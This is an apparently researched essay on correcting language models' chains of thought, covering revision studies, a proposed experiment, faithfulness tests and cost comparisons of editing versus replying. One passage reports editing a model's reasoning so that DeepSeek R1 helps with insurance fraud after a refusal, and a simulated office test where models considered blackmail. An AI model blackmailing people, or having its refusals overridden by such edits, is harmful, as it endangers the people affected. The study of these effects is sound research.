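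When Sommers asked students why they hadn't changed more, they typically said something like "I knew something larger was wrong", and that moving words around wouldn't have helped. She concluded that they were willing to revise but had methods only for improving words and sentences, not for reorganizing a line of reasoning.

People may also leave the later steps alone because they don't know how to fix them, even when they see that the steps are wrong and are willing to correct them. Most adults could recalculate the discount in the pens order, but a user who realizes that the objects in the physics problem accelerate might still be unable to work out the tension. More time or money wouldn't help that user much, but a worked example might.

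Sommers's evidence is limited because she describes the differences through quotations and general statements, without giving frequencies, and because the two groups differed in age and occupation as well as writing experience. Participants also mostly revised their own essays. Each suggested revisions to a stranger's text too, which is closer to editing a model's chain of reasoning, but Sommers doesn't report those results separately.

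In *La révision de texte*, Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997) asked 35 secondary-school students and eight teachers of French to revise four stories they hadn't written. The stories had problems at different levels, from the wording to the overall structure. The students' revisions differed from the teachers' in both number and impact. This suggests that novices and experts also differ when they revise other people's writing, though eight teachers are a small comparison group.

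The levels in that study come from a model that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981. It separates surface changes from changes of meaning, and divides changes of meaning into local ones and ones that alter the gist of the text. Changing the gist of an essay usually means rewriting a good deal, but in the pens chain, changing one digit in the price changes the total, which is the gist of the chain. An inexperienced editor who only makes small changes could therefore start the right repair without noticing that it affects everything that follows.

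A later model of revision, by John Hayes and colleagues (1987), gives more weight to understanding, and Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990) explain that it includes both comprehending and producing text. They define a revision strategy as a procedure for choosing the order of corrections. That order could matter a great deal in a chain of reasoning. Someone who corrects the price and then reads forward will reach the discount next, but someone who starts at the wrong total and works back may correct the price last and never return to the steps they have already checked.

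Less skilled writers may, however, revise less partly because they try less. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes argues that models of writing need to account for motivation as well as thinking. He cites a study in which students admitted to college as "basic" writers participated much less than others in an improvement activity. Less skilled writers may also try less because they have learned that their revisions don't help, so comparing novices with experts can't cleanly separate effort from skill.

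On balance, this research suggests that Zhou and colleagues' explanation is too simple when applied to inexperienced users, who may not see what needs to change or know how to change it. But the writers in these studies couldn't ask a model to rewrite the rest of their text. Experienced editors might leave more of a chain unchanged than novices, because they understand that the model will replace it.

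### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A good experiment would vary the length of the ending and what happens to the text after the edit. Participants would correct price calculations like the pens order, so that nearly everyone could do the arithmetic. The researchers would mark the first error and supply the right value, because the aim is to test what people do next, not whether they can find the mistake.

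Half of the participants would get reasoning chains with three dependent steps, and half would get chains with twelve. Twelve steps should be enough to make complete repair tedious without exhausting everyone. Longer chains would also be useful, since Runtao Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows how people would make sense of chains that run to thousands of tokens.

Half of each group would learn that the model will write a new ending from their edit, and would see it do so in a practice round. The other half would learn that the edited text goes to a customer unchanged. Everyone would receive a bonus for a correct final quote. Another version of the task would highlight the dependent steps, to test whether people leave them alone because they don't see the connection.

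The chains should also include a few later steps that don't depend on the error, such as a calculation of the delivery date. Someone who understands how the steps connect will keep these and change the ones that do depend on the error. If they delete everything after the edit instead, they may not have looked at the later steps.

For every later step, software would record whether the participant deleted it, updated it correctly, updated it wrongly or left it unchanged. It should also record the order of the changes and the time between them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern among the steps that remain out of date.

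| Comparison | Saving effort | Expecting the model to rewrite | Not seeing the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text goes to a customer instead of back to the model | Fewer out-of-date steps, but still some | Almost none | About as many |
| Twelve dependent steps instead of three, with the text going to a customer | A larger share out of date | Almost none either way | Little change, if the connections are equally clear |
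| Dependent steps highlighted | Somewhat fewer | No change while the model rewrites | Far fewer |
| Participants say afterwards what they knowingly left | They name the steps | They name the steps or say the model would replace them | They name none |

Highlighting alone can't show whether people leave later steps uncorrected to save effort or because they don't see the connection, since it also saves them the work of searching. Researchers should therefore also ask participants afterwards which mistakes they knowingly left. They should ask this before showing the steps again, because a second look could reveal problems participants missed the first time. Even then, people may say they left a mistake on purpose because they don't want to look careless.

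Comparing the two instructions would take about 95 people per group. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 60% of people left out-of-date steps when the model would rewrite them and 40% did so when it wouldn't. Testing whether the effect of length changes with the instructions would take a larger sample. If everyone edited one chain, detecting a 20-point difference between the two length effects would take about 190 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 750 in all. Having each person edit several chains would reduce that number, but participants would soon learn what the researchers were looking for.

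## What does the model do with later steps that were left unchanged?

Suppose the clerk at the pen supplier corrects the product in the second step from 278 to 288 and changes nothing else. The discount is still 27.8, and the last line still ends in 255.2. A language model has no separate record of which numbers are current, so the effect of the old steps depends first on whether the system sends them to the model.

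### Three designs, one edit

In the first design, the system discards everything after the edit and has the model continue. The model receives the order, "12 × 8 = 96 pens" and "96 × 3 = 288", and writes the third step. The text gives 288 as the product and doesn't contain 27.8, so the natural next calculation is 10% of 288. The discount comes to £28.80 and the total to £264.20. It doesn't matter why the clerk left the later steps alone, because the model never receives them.

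In the second design, the system returns the whole edited chain and asks only for the answer. The model reads five steps in which 288 appears once and 278 twice, and the last number before the answer is 255.2. To reach £264.20, it has to notice that step 3 uses the old product and redo three calculations, perhaps with no room to write them down. Copying 255.2 is much simpler. The model could also use the new product but keep the old discount, which gives 288 − 27.8 = 260.2 and a total of £265.20. This new wrong answer is only £1 too high, so the clerk is less likely to spot it.

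In the third design, the system saves the edit but leaves the old answer of £255.20 on the screen. The model does not run again until the clerk sends another message. If the clerk then asks for the bill to be split between two offices, the model reads a conversation with 288 in the chain and £255.20 in the answer, and may give £127.60 each instead of the correct £132.10.

### When the old ending is gone

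von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the first design on a large scale, though they mostly put disruptions into chains instead of taking errors out. They used nine open-weight reasoning models and 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic, all of which every model had solved. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text just before the cut. Then the same model continued from there eight times.

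There were seven kinds of change. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a rewording of everything before the cut. Two added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a reasoning chain about something else.

A model counted as recovering if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. In most conditions, the models recovered almost every time. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Recovery made the chains longer. After a wrong step, seven of the nine models wrote roughly 9% to 20% more than in their original chains, while one, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote nearly five times as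 much.

A model that can recover from a wrong step should have little trouble continuing from a right one, which is encouraging for the clerk. But von Recum and colleagues chose problems that the models could already solve, whereas people edit chains because the model has failed. Recovery in their study also meant overriding the inserted text, and a model might override the clerk's edit in the same way. If the customer decides to collect the pens, and the clerk deletes the £5 delivery charge from the chain but not from the order, a model that checks its steps against the order may put the £5 back. They didn't test edits that express what the user wants.

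Of all the changes, rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the meaning. The reworded chains contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in untouched chains expressed doubt, compared with under 8% after rewording. An editor who tidies up a model's hesitant prose may therefore make the model less likely to catch a later mistake.

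The edit itself may also be wrong. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on partial solutions that contained an arithmetic error, as if the clerk had typed 298. Accuracy fell by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o mini continues from the error as if it were correct, while Gemini 3 Flash catches it. Using a larger model therefore gives some protection against an editor's mistake.

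### When the old ending stays

The second design is riskier. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave models reasoning chains whose end results conflicted with the correct steps before them, much like the chain left by the clerk's half-finished repair. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem correctly, then changed one or more digits in the results at the ends of its calculations and left the working alone. They returned the chain with the question under the words "Below is your previous thought."

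The tasks were additions of a 15-digit and a 13-digit number, multiplications of an 8-digit by a 7-digit number, and six word problems with large numbers. For each answer, they calculated

r = T / (2T − A)

where T is the number of digits they had changed and A is the number of those changes that appeared in the model's answer. The score is 0.5 if the model resisted completely and 1 if it adopted every changed digit, so it isn't a percentage. On the word problems, where they changed one digit, an average score of R normally means that the model adopted the wrong result in a share 2R − 1 of cases.

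| Model | Word problems | Long additions | Long multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | – | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

On the word problems, three models adopted the wrong result every time, o1 did so in a third of cases, and o3-mini never did.

In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 got every partial sum right until the last, where it added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 and wrote 159,973,389,714,262. That is too high by exactly a million and matches the planted result. Models also wrote less when a result was already there, sometimes cutting their reasoning time by more than 60%. They resisted the planted result better when more of its digits were wrong, probably because the discrepancy was larger. An old total of £255.20 where the correct one is £264.20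 doesn't look absurd, so a model could easily keep it.

These samples are much too small to rank the models. The arithmetic averages appear to come from about six trials each. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving an answer on three of the six word problems, so its score of 1.00 covers at most three questions. Cui and colleagues could trigger the same failure by sending the model its own earlier reasoning unchanged, which is a separate reason not to return a whole chain.

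Warning the model that its earlier thinking was wrong lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on the word problems from 1.00 to 0.83 but raised o3-mini's from 0.50 to 0.75. Forcing the reply to open with an admission of error brought both scores to 0.50. This method requires developers to write the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic's newer models don't allow.

All five models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated this exact test on newer ones. The most similar large experiment is in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). They edited structured reasoning, such as a completed checklist, and returned it as the beginning of the model's own reply, leaving the model only the answer to write. They chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the answer. In a chemistry-marking task, for example, the mark equals the number of checklist items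 set to true. Changing one item from true to false should lower a mark of 7 to 6, and in the paper's printed example it does.

They tested twelve open-weight models ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. The table shows how often the answer followed from the structure, before and after the edit. The averages are simple means of the twelve models' published figures.

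| Task | Before the edit, average | After the edit, average | Before, largest model | After, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers with a checklist | 63% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Checking claims with yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% | 66% | 77% |
| Predicting what a program returns | 46% | 30% | 74% | 17% |

The largest model, from the Qwen 3 family, followed the edited checklist but mostly ignored the edited record of a program's variables. It could work out the result from the program, whereas a chemistry mark is hard to guess without the checklist. More capable models may therefore be worse at following an edit when the question gives them another way to reach the answer. Ignoring the edit would do no harm in the pens order, since the order and the corrected product both lead to £264.20, but it would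 matter if the clerk had changed an assumption.

Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for anyone trying to repair a chain, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers could test corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

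Most of the study's edits also left no later steps out of date. Checklist items don't depend on each other, and in the printed program example, the edit changes the last recorded value. In the pens chain, three unchanged lines follow the edit, and all of them support the old total. I expect models to do worse there, though the study doesn't test it.

The most effective remedy was to have the model pass the edited structure to a program that computed the answer. In most cases, this nearly closed the gap between the model's consistency before and after an edit. Instructions helped much less. When a prompt told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", the share of cases that were consistent both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task, but fell from 31% to 21% on the claims. Training that rewarded the model for following edits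 raised the chemistry figure to 73% and left the claims figure at 29%.

Reasoning models may be better at noticing that unchanged steps no longer fit an edit, if they can check the chain before answering. von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 located the first error in 91% of faulty chains of multi-step arithmetic, compared with 44% for GPT-4. But they had asked the models to look for an error, while a system that sends an edited chain back to a model usually asks only for the answer.

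### How Deep Interaction clears the old steps

Zhou and colleagues built a version of the first design. Their program finds the edit by comparing the two chains. In the pens chain, it would mark the corrected calculation and keep its numbers. It would trim the first step and mask its numbers, leaving something like "find the number of pens". The model still receives the full order, so it has the quantities.

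The program deletes the text after the edit but keeps section headings, because a heading such as "Apply the discount" indicates the method without giving a result. The pens chain has no headings, so the program deletes all three old steps. A second language model, the reprompter, then rewrites what remains as a short prompt. Zhou and colleagues include the reprompter because, in their preliminary tests, the first model could still return to its old wrong ending when the edited text stayed too close to the original.

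To train a small reprompter, they had a model repeatedly shorten edited chains. They kept each shorter version only if the solver still reached the right answer with it, and stopped after three failures in a row. Because this procedure selects prompts only by whether the solver gets the right answer, the prompts may not preserve what the user wrote.

In the physics problem with two weights on a string, for example, the rewritten prompt leaves out both the user's 4 N and the rule for splitting it. It says only that the driving force "is the difference", and it still contains part of the original mistake about constant velocity. The model therefore reportedly succeeded with less help than the user had tried to give it.

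Zhou and colleagues tested their system with parts removed on Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university-entrance questions with images. The correction rate fell by 23.31% without the text processing and by 17.57% without the reprompter, though they don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Text processing covers emphasis, trimming, deletion and masking, and they removed all four at once. The result supports using the four together, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from deleting the old steps. A test that restored only those steps and kept the rest of the processing would measure this directly.

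They also checked whether the reprompter preserved the user's correction. GPT-4o rated 538 of 617 pairs of edited and rewritten text from the same question set (87.2%) as faithful. The model then made the correction successfully in 89.0% of the faithful cases and in 69.6% of the other 79. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but edits that are hard to rewrite may also be hard to act on.

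About one edit in eight, then, lost or changed something important before it reached the model. The effect on accuracy was small. If the unfaithful cases had succeeded as often as the faithful ones, the overall success rate would have risen from about 86.5% to 89%. The effect on the user may matter more, because when a rewriter silently drops a condition, the result can be a correct solution to the wrong problem. A faithful rewriter, however, also passes on the user's mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may follow a wrong correction and then rationalize the result.

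### What "Theorem 1" proves

The paper offers a mathematical reason for rewriting the edited text. Its Theorem 1 states that any prefix, once someone adds it to the input, "locks the distribution" of what follows. The equation behind it is narrower. If x is the question and y₁…yₖ are the first k tokens of the model's output, then

p(rest | x, y₁…yₖ) = p(rest | x ∘ y₁…yₖ)

The left side is the probability of each possible continuation while the model is writing. The right side is the probability after someone pastes the tokens written so far after the question (∘ means joining two texts) and asks the model to continue. The two are equal because the model computes its next token from the same text in both cases. If the clerk pastes back "12 × 8 = 96 pens. 96 × 3 = 278" without correcting it, the model will probably compute a discount of 27.8 again.

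This is true, but it is close to a definition, and it applies only while the prefix stays the same. Once the clerk changes 278 to 288, the prefix is different, and the theorem can't be used to predict whether the probabilities that follow will be nearly the same or completely different. It therefore can't explain why a model would repeat its old ending after an edit, which is the problem the rewriting is supposed to solve. The theorem doesn't apply even to an unedited chain if the system moves it into a new user message, as Deep Interaction does, because the surrounding tokens are different.

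The explanation may be more ordinary. The user may have corrected a number without removing the cause of the mistake, such as a misread diagram. A later step may contain its own error, like averaging the two weights in the physics problem. Or the model may be copying old numbers that are still in the text.

The paper's other two theorems don't show that the processing improves the output either. Theorem 2 states that some rewordings with the same meaning change the model's output, but this is already one of its assumptions, and a changed output isn't necessarily a better one. Theorem 3 is about deleting irrelevant text. According to its proof, deletion can neither reduce nor increase the information that the input carries about the output, which would mean that deletion makes no difference. The ablation is better evidence for the processing than any of the three theorems.

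### Does the answer depend on the written steps at all?

All of this assumes that the model uses the written chain to reach its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if the model uses it this way. They often test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), for instance, a language model rewrites one intermediate step at a time into a plausible but factually different one. The step counts as faithful only if the final answer changes.

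The half-repaired pens chain shows how this can mislead. If the clerk changes the product and the answer stays at £255.20, the test would classify the second step as unfaithful. But the model may have copied £255.20 from the last line, in which case it relied heavily on the chain and used the wrong part of it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by removing every step after the one it corrupts, as in the first design.

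A changed answer is ambiguous too. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that the model may only be reacting to a transcript that has become inconsistent. The paper proposes a stricter test, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers would prepare a version of the problem in which one step has a different result, copy the activity from that step into the original run, and check whether the answer switches to the one the new result implies. In the pens example, only £264.20 would pass the test. An answer of £265.20 would show that the change had disturbed the calculation, but not that the model had carried the new product through the later steps.

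*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after researchers insert an error into the chain. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning, distinguishes models that correct the flaw openly from those that correct it silently, and classes silent correction as unfaithful in its examples. In the clerk's case, a silent correction would give a total of £264.20 while the chain still showed a discount of 27.8. The quote would be right, but anyone who later checked the working would think it was wrong.

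Editing a reasoning model's chain of thought can change its actions as well as its calculations. Some researchers insert sentences while the model is still writing the chain, for example to discourage blackmail in a simulated office task. Inserting the text at random points generally worked better than replacing particular phrases. Regenerating a passage until an unwanted phrase disappeared did little, because the model expressed the same plan in other words.

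A single edit was sometimes not enough, even though the model regenerated everything after it. In one test, the researchers tried to make DeepSeek R1 help with insurance fraud. After they replaced one sentence that pointed towards refusal, the model reasoned its way back to refusing, and it complied only after a second replacement. The model should be less likely to undo a corrected product, since the order supports the correction. In about one in six of 30 failed attempts at this kind of steering, the edits changed the chain but not the answer. In several of those, the model wrote the requested material in its chain but declined to give it in the reply.

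## Does correcting the chain work better, and cost less, than replying or starting again?

In 2023, *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* introduced the Manual Correction System, an early attempt to estimate the cost of correcting chains. The system used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that got nearly half of a standard set of school maths problems wrong. Its designers wanted people to review only the problems where the model had probably made a mistake.

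To find those problems, the system has the model write five chains for each one and measures how much their answers disagree:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of chains that end in answer a. H would be 0 if all five chains for the pens order gave £255.20, 0.67 if three gave £264.20 and two gave £255.20, and 1.61 if all five totals differed. The system ranks the problems by H and passes the top 40% to a person, who corrects only the chain the model rated most probable. The model then answers again from the corrected chain.

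The ranking works well when the model makes different mistakes on different attempts. On SingleEq, a set of 508 word problems, all five answers agreed on 369 problems, and 98% of those answers were right. The other 139 problems contained about 68 of the 76 mistakes. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, all five answers were identical for more than half of the questions the model got wrong, so the system would put those questions at the bottom of the list.

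### One sentence at a time

The reviewer may modify, add or delete a single sentence. In the paper's examples, one reviewer changes a sum from 303 to 383, and another deletes a step that subtracts nine sweets from eight oranges. A third adds the step 47 − 36 = 11 to a chain that calculates that a park has 36 willows and 47 oaks but wrongly gives the difference as 47.

On several tasks, one-sentence edits could not fix most of the faulty chains, according to the paper's own counts, although the paper claims that they can. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they could not repair 478 of 568 faulty chains (84%), for instance because the model had misread the question or used the wrong formula. When people checked every GSM8K chain, accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 63.8%. But on a task of joining the last letters of words, one-sentence edits could repair 88% of the faulty chains.

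| Task | Model alone | Vote among five chains | Manual correction | Correction and vote | Seconds to correct a sentence | Seconds to correct the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 85.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 30 | 60 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 16 | 48 |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 45 | 77 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 62.2% | 24 | 36 |
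| Last letters | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 18 | 28 |

Across all twelve tasks, checking and correcting a sentence took 28 seconds on average and correcting a whole chain took 52, though the paper doesn't give the number of people timed.

Voting is a form of starting again in which the model writes several new chains and the system takes the most common answer. It beat manual correction on five of the twelve tasks and needed no human work. Combining the two methods generally worked best because they fixed different mistakes. A new attempt often avoided a misreading of the question, while a person was better at correcting calculations.

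### A cheap reviewer and an expensive model

The paper calculates the average cost per problem as

C = (N + 1) · m + α · h

where N is the number of chains the model writes first, m is the price of running the model once, α is the share of problems a person reviews, and h is the price of one human correction. The extra run produces the final answer. For SingleEq, the designers used N = 5, m = $0.08, α = 0.4 and h = $0.0625, which is 30 seconds' work at $7.50 an hour. The model therefore cost 6 × $0.08 = $0.48, and the person cost 0.4 × $0.0625 = $0.025, for a total of $0.505. The same formula with times instead of prices gives 6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 30 = 16.8 seconds.

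| Plan | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0.08 | 0.8 s | 85.0% |
| Vote among ten chains | $0.80 | 8 s | 92.5% |
| Manual correction | $0.505 | 16.8 s | 92.5% |
| Manual correction and vote | $0.505 | 16.8 s | 94.1% |
| Person alone | $0.125 | 60 s | 93.2% |

Manual correction reduced human work from 60 seconds a problem to 12, but it cost four times as much as having a person solve everything and was slightly less accurate. Adding the vote made it more accurate than the person by less than one point. The system would cost less than the person only if a run of the model cost under about 1.7 cents at the same wage, or if the person earned more than $36 an hour at the same model price. The prices are out of date, but the formula can still be used to work out when a review saves money.

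The designers also tried to calculate the best mix of human and model work from user satisfaction. They fitted a formula that multiplies the amount of model use by the amount of human work, each raised to a power. If either amount is zero, so is the predicted satisfaction. But the five users who rated each method gave the person alone 86.4 and the model alone 81.6, so the formula can't be used to compare a mixture with either one alone.

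### Editing against replying

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou and colleagues compared direct editing with correction by reply. Their largest test used 20,000 difficult questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. The model answered each question and then received up to four rounds of correction.

| Questions solved | Reply | Direct editing | Direct editing, expert mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 54.15% | 54.15% | 54.15% |
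| Within one correction | 65.18% | 74.89% | 82.36% |
| Within two | 72.93% | 79.27% | 86.45% |
| Within three | 78.72% | 81.52% | 89.55% |
| Within four | 80.35% | 86.69% | 92.41% |

These percentages include the questions the model had solved without help. Of the questions it had failed, the model solved 24% after one reply and 45% after one edit. Two replies worked nearly as well as one edit, and three nearly as well as two edits. In expert mode, the user may also do some of the calculation, so that column partly measures the expert's knowledge.

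The researchers ran each dataset twice and counted a question as solved if either run succeeded, which raises all of these figures. The advantage of editing depended on the model. After one correction on Gaokao-MM, the university-entrance questions, editing was ahead by 4.2 percentage points for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, but by 1.2 points for one with 7 billion. The paper's headline improvement of over 25% refers to relative increases, such as the rise in the correction rate for maths from 55% to 72%.

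Zhou and colleagues also report that editing used about 40% fewer tokens. Most of that saving arises because an edited chain replaces the old one, so the input doesn't grow as it does with replies. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, each chain 400 and each reply 50. The first reply sends the model 550 tokens and the second sends 1,000, because the conversation now contains two chains. Replies would use fewer tokens if the system shortened the conversation, which Zhou and colleagues didn't do. Their token counts also leave out questions that neither run solved in time.

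In the small user study, people took 14.2 per edit and 19.7 per reply, but the paper doesn't give the unit. If it is seconds, the times probably leave out most of the checking, since undergraduates in Runtao Zhou and colleagues' experiment needed about a minute to judge a short maths solution. Satisfaction with the correction was 8.5 for editing and 7.1 for replying, and overall satisfaction was 7.6 for editing and 6.0 for replying. The paper gives no significance test for the times and doesn't report the number of participants, so we can't tell whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

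The large test has no condition in which the model just tries again, but a smaller comparison suggests how much that could matter. After a first attempt that solved 81.6% of the problems, Deep Interaction reached 91.8% in the second round. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer without human help, reached 88.7%, a gain about 70% as large. By the fifth round, Self-Refine was at 90.6% and Deep Interaction at 96.8%, so outside help mattered more for the problems that remained. A stepwise method called Interactive Reasoning, which is also the title of the paper on Hippo, reached 96.1%.

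Editing may save work if the same question comes up again. When the researchers repeated questions and supplied the final corrected chain, the model answered 92.0% correctly, compared with 61.3% when they supplied the whole dialogue. When they changed the numbers in the questions, accuracy fell to 58.8% with the corrected chain and 27.2% with the dialogue. A clerk who prices similar orders every day could reuse a corrected chain, but this would be risky because the model still got about 41% of the changed questions wrong.

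### A simulated user with the answer key

Most of the corrections in these tests came from QAgent, the program that compares the model's answer with a reference solution. Real users rarely have a reference solution, so they have to work out whether the answer is wrong and what the right one is. That work is much of the effort a comparison of correction methods should measure, but QAgent's corrections don't require it.

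The feedback in the paper's examples can also reveal the answer. In the geometry exercise, the last reply states that the x-coordinate should be 3/2. It's unclear whether QAgent or a person wrote that reply, but when the model succeeds after feedback like this, it mainly shows that the model accepted the correction. This applies to both methods, so it doesn't by itself favour editing, but the success rates overstate how well either method would work for users who have to find the correction themselves.

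It is also unclear how QAgent edited chains, because its pseudocode only adds feedback to the question. If the researchers used that procedure for the editing condition, editing's advantage over replying could come from leaving out the old conversation. Another of their tests is consistent with this. When they gave the model three rounds of dialogue history instead of an edited chain, first-round success fell by 8.97% and the correction rate by 10.89%.

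Other experiments also suggest that a model's old answer makes it harder to correct. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models received a short correct note after getting a question wrong. They ended on the right answer 23.3% of the time when the wrong solution appeared as their own earlier turn, and 44.8% when it appeared as somebody else's. Adding a true explanation to the note helped much more than changing who seemed to have made the mistake, raising those figures to 71.4% and 80.0%. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when it stayed in the transcript, mainly because its text was there to copy.

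Users may therefore get part of the benefit of editing by starting a new chat with the original question and a note that 96 × 3 is 288. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing this. Such a test would separate the effect of a clean start from that of an edited chain.

Replies also work better when they name the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this with planted errors and model-written feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 81.7% of cases without feedback, 84.9% when the feedback only said the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when it named the problem. Since vague feedback helped only a little, comparing editing with vague replies would make editing look better than it should.

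Zhou and colleagues checked QAgent against students from leading universities on 200 of the hardest problems that the model had initially failed.

| Problems solved within | QAgent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0 | 10 |
| Two rounds | 50 | 58 |
| Three rounds | 100 | 112 |
| Four rounds | 150 | 172 |

The students did slightly better in every round, which suggests that QAgent doesn't exaggerate what well-educated people can do with a reference solution or strong subject knowledge. But QAgent's results go up by exactly 50 each time, possibly because the researchers chose 50 problems from each round in which QAgent had succeeded, plus 50 that it never solved. If so, its row shows how they picked the problems rather than how well it performed on them. The table also compares only totals, so the students and QAgent may have succeeded on different problems. It doesn't separate editing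 from replying either, so it can't confirm that the difference between the two methods would be the same for people.

QAgent's judgements of whether an answer is right have better support. In a sample of 400 questions, people found 189 wrong answers. QAgent marked 177 of those as wrong, along with 12 right answers. That makes it reasonable to use QAgent to count solved questions, but judging an answer against a reference solution is a different task from correcting a chain as a user would.

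### Step feedback from 80 people

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) asked people to find and correct a model's real mistakes. Each participant checked four GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they commented on the faulty step. The system then kept the steps up to that point, added the comment, and had the model rewrite the rest.

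One group saw ordinary chains, and the other saw chains made of self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. The second group could also click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it relied on. Both groups appear to have corrected the chains through step feedback, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting a chain and doesn't show whether step feedback works better than a reply.

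| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected | 36% (13 people) | 60% (24 people) |

People rated the self-contained steps as easier to use and more useful. Schröppel compared these ratings with one-sided tests, which can only detect an improvement. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.04 for ease of use and 0.09 for usefulness, so only the difference in ease of use would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

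The performance measures, by contrast, all favoured the ordinary chain, but none of the differences was significant. The correction rates are especially uncertain because they cover only people who had recognized at least one mistake. Based on the reported standard errors, the true difference in correction rates could plausibly range from 54 points in favour of the ordinary chain to 6 points in favour of the self-contained steps.

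Only 13 of the 37 people with self-contained steps and 24 of the 43 with ordinary chains recognized a wrong solution at all. These counts and the overall accuracy imply that the first group caught between about a quarter and a third of the wrong solutions, and the second between about a third and just over half. People fixed at most 13% of the wrong solutions with self-contained steps and at most a third with ordinary chains. Lim's students noticed 94% of faulty chains, but under much easier conditions.

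Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of structure. With Llama 3.3 70B, the self-contained chains averaged 1,089 tokens, including hidden formatting, compared with 345 for ordinary chains. Llama's mistakes also differed between the groups, because each group's solutions came from a different prompt. The format was meant to reduce cognitive load, but Schröppel measured neither load nor time and leaves the question for future research. The study's ease-of-use rating isn't a reliable measure of mental effort, since people may find a page easy to use because they don't check it closely.

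The exclusions could also have affected the results. Schröppel kept 80 of 122 recruits, removing those who failed attention checks or copied text from a problem or solution at least twice. The copying rule was meant to stop people from using outside tools, but people may also copy text to quote the step they're complaining about, so the rule may have removed some careful correctors.

### Cutting and adding steps in a graph

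*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) let people correct reasoning chains from Llama 2 70B, an older open-weight model, in a graph with one box per step. Users can flag a doubtful step, prune a step and everything after it, or graft on a new step of their own. The model then continues from the remaining steps and the user's addition.

In the paper's example, a farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model must count the legs on the farm. It correctly gets 36 legs for the cows and 62 for the chickens, which makes 98, but then adds two for the farmer. The user pruned that step and the final total of 100 and stopped there, which took less than 15 seconds. This was an easy case because the error came near the end. An ordinary chain is a single line in this system, so pruning a mistake about the cows in the second step would also remove the correct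 chicken calculation, and the model would have to write it again.

The comparison group saw the chain but could only accept the answer or regenerate the whole solution, so this is the most direct comparison of correcting with starting again.

| Task | Regenerate or accept | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| StrategyQA | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning tasks, such as scheduling a conference | 68.0% | 92.0% |

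The gain of up to 24 points comes from 100 planning tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. Human evaluators judged the answers, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew which system had produced each one.

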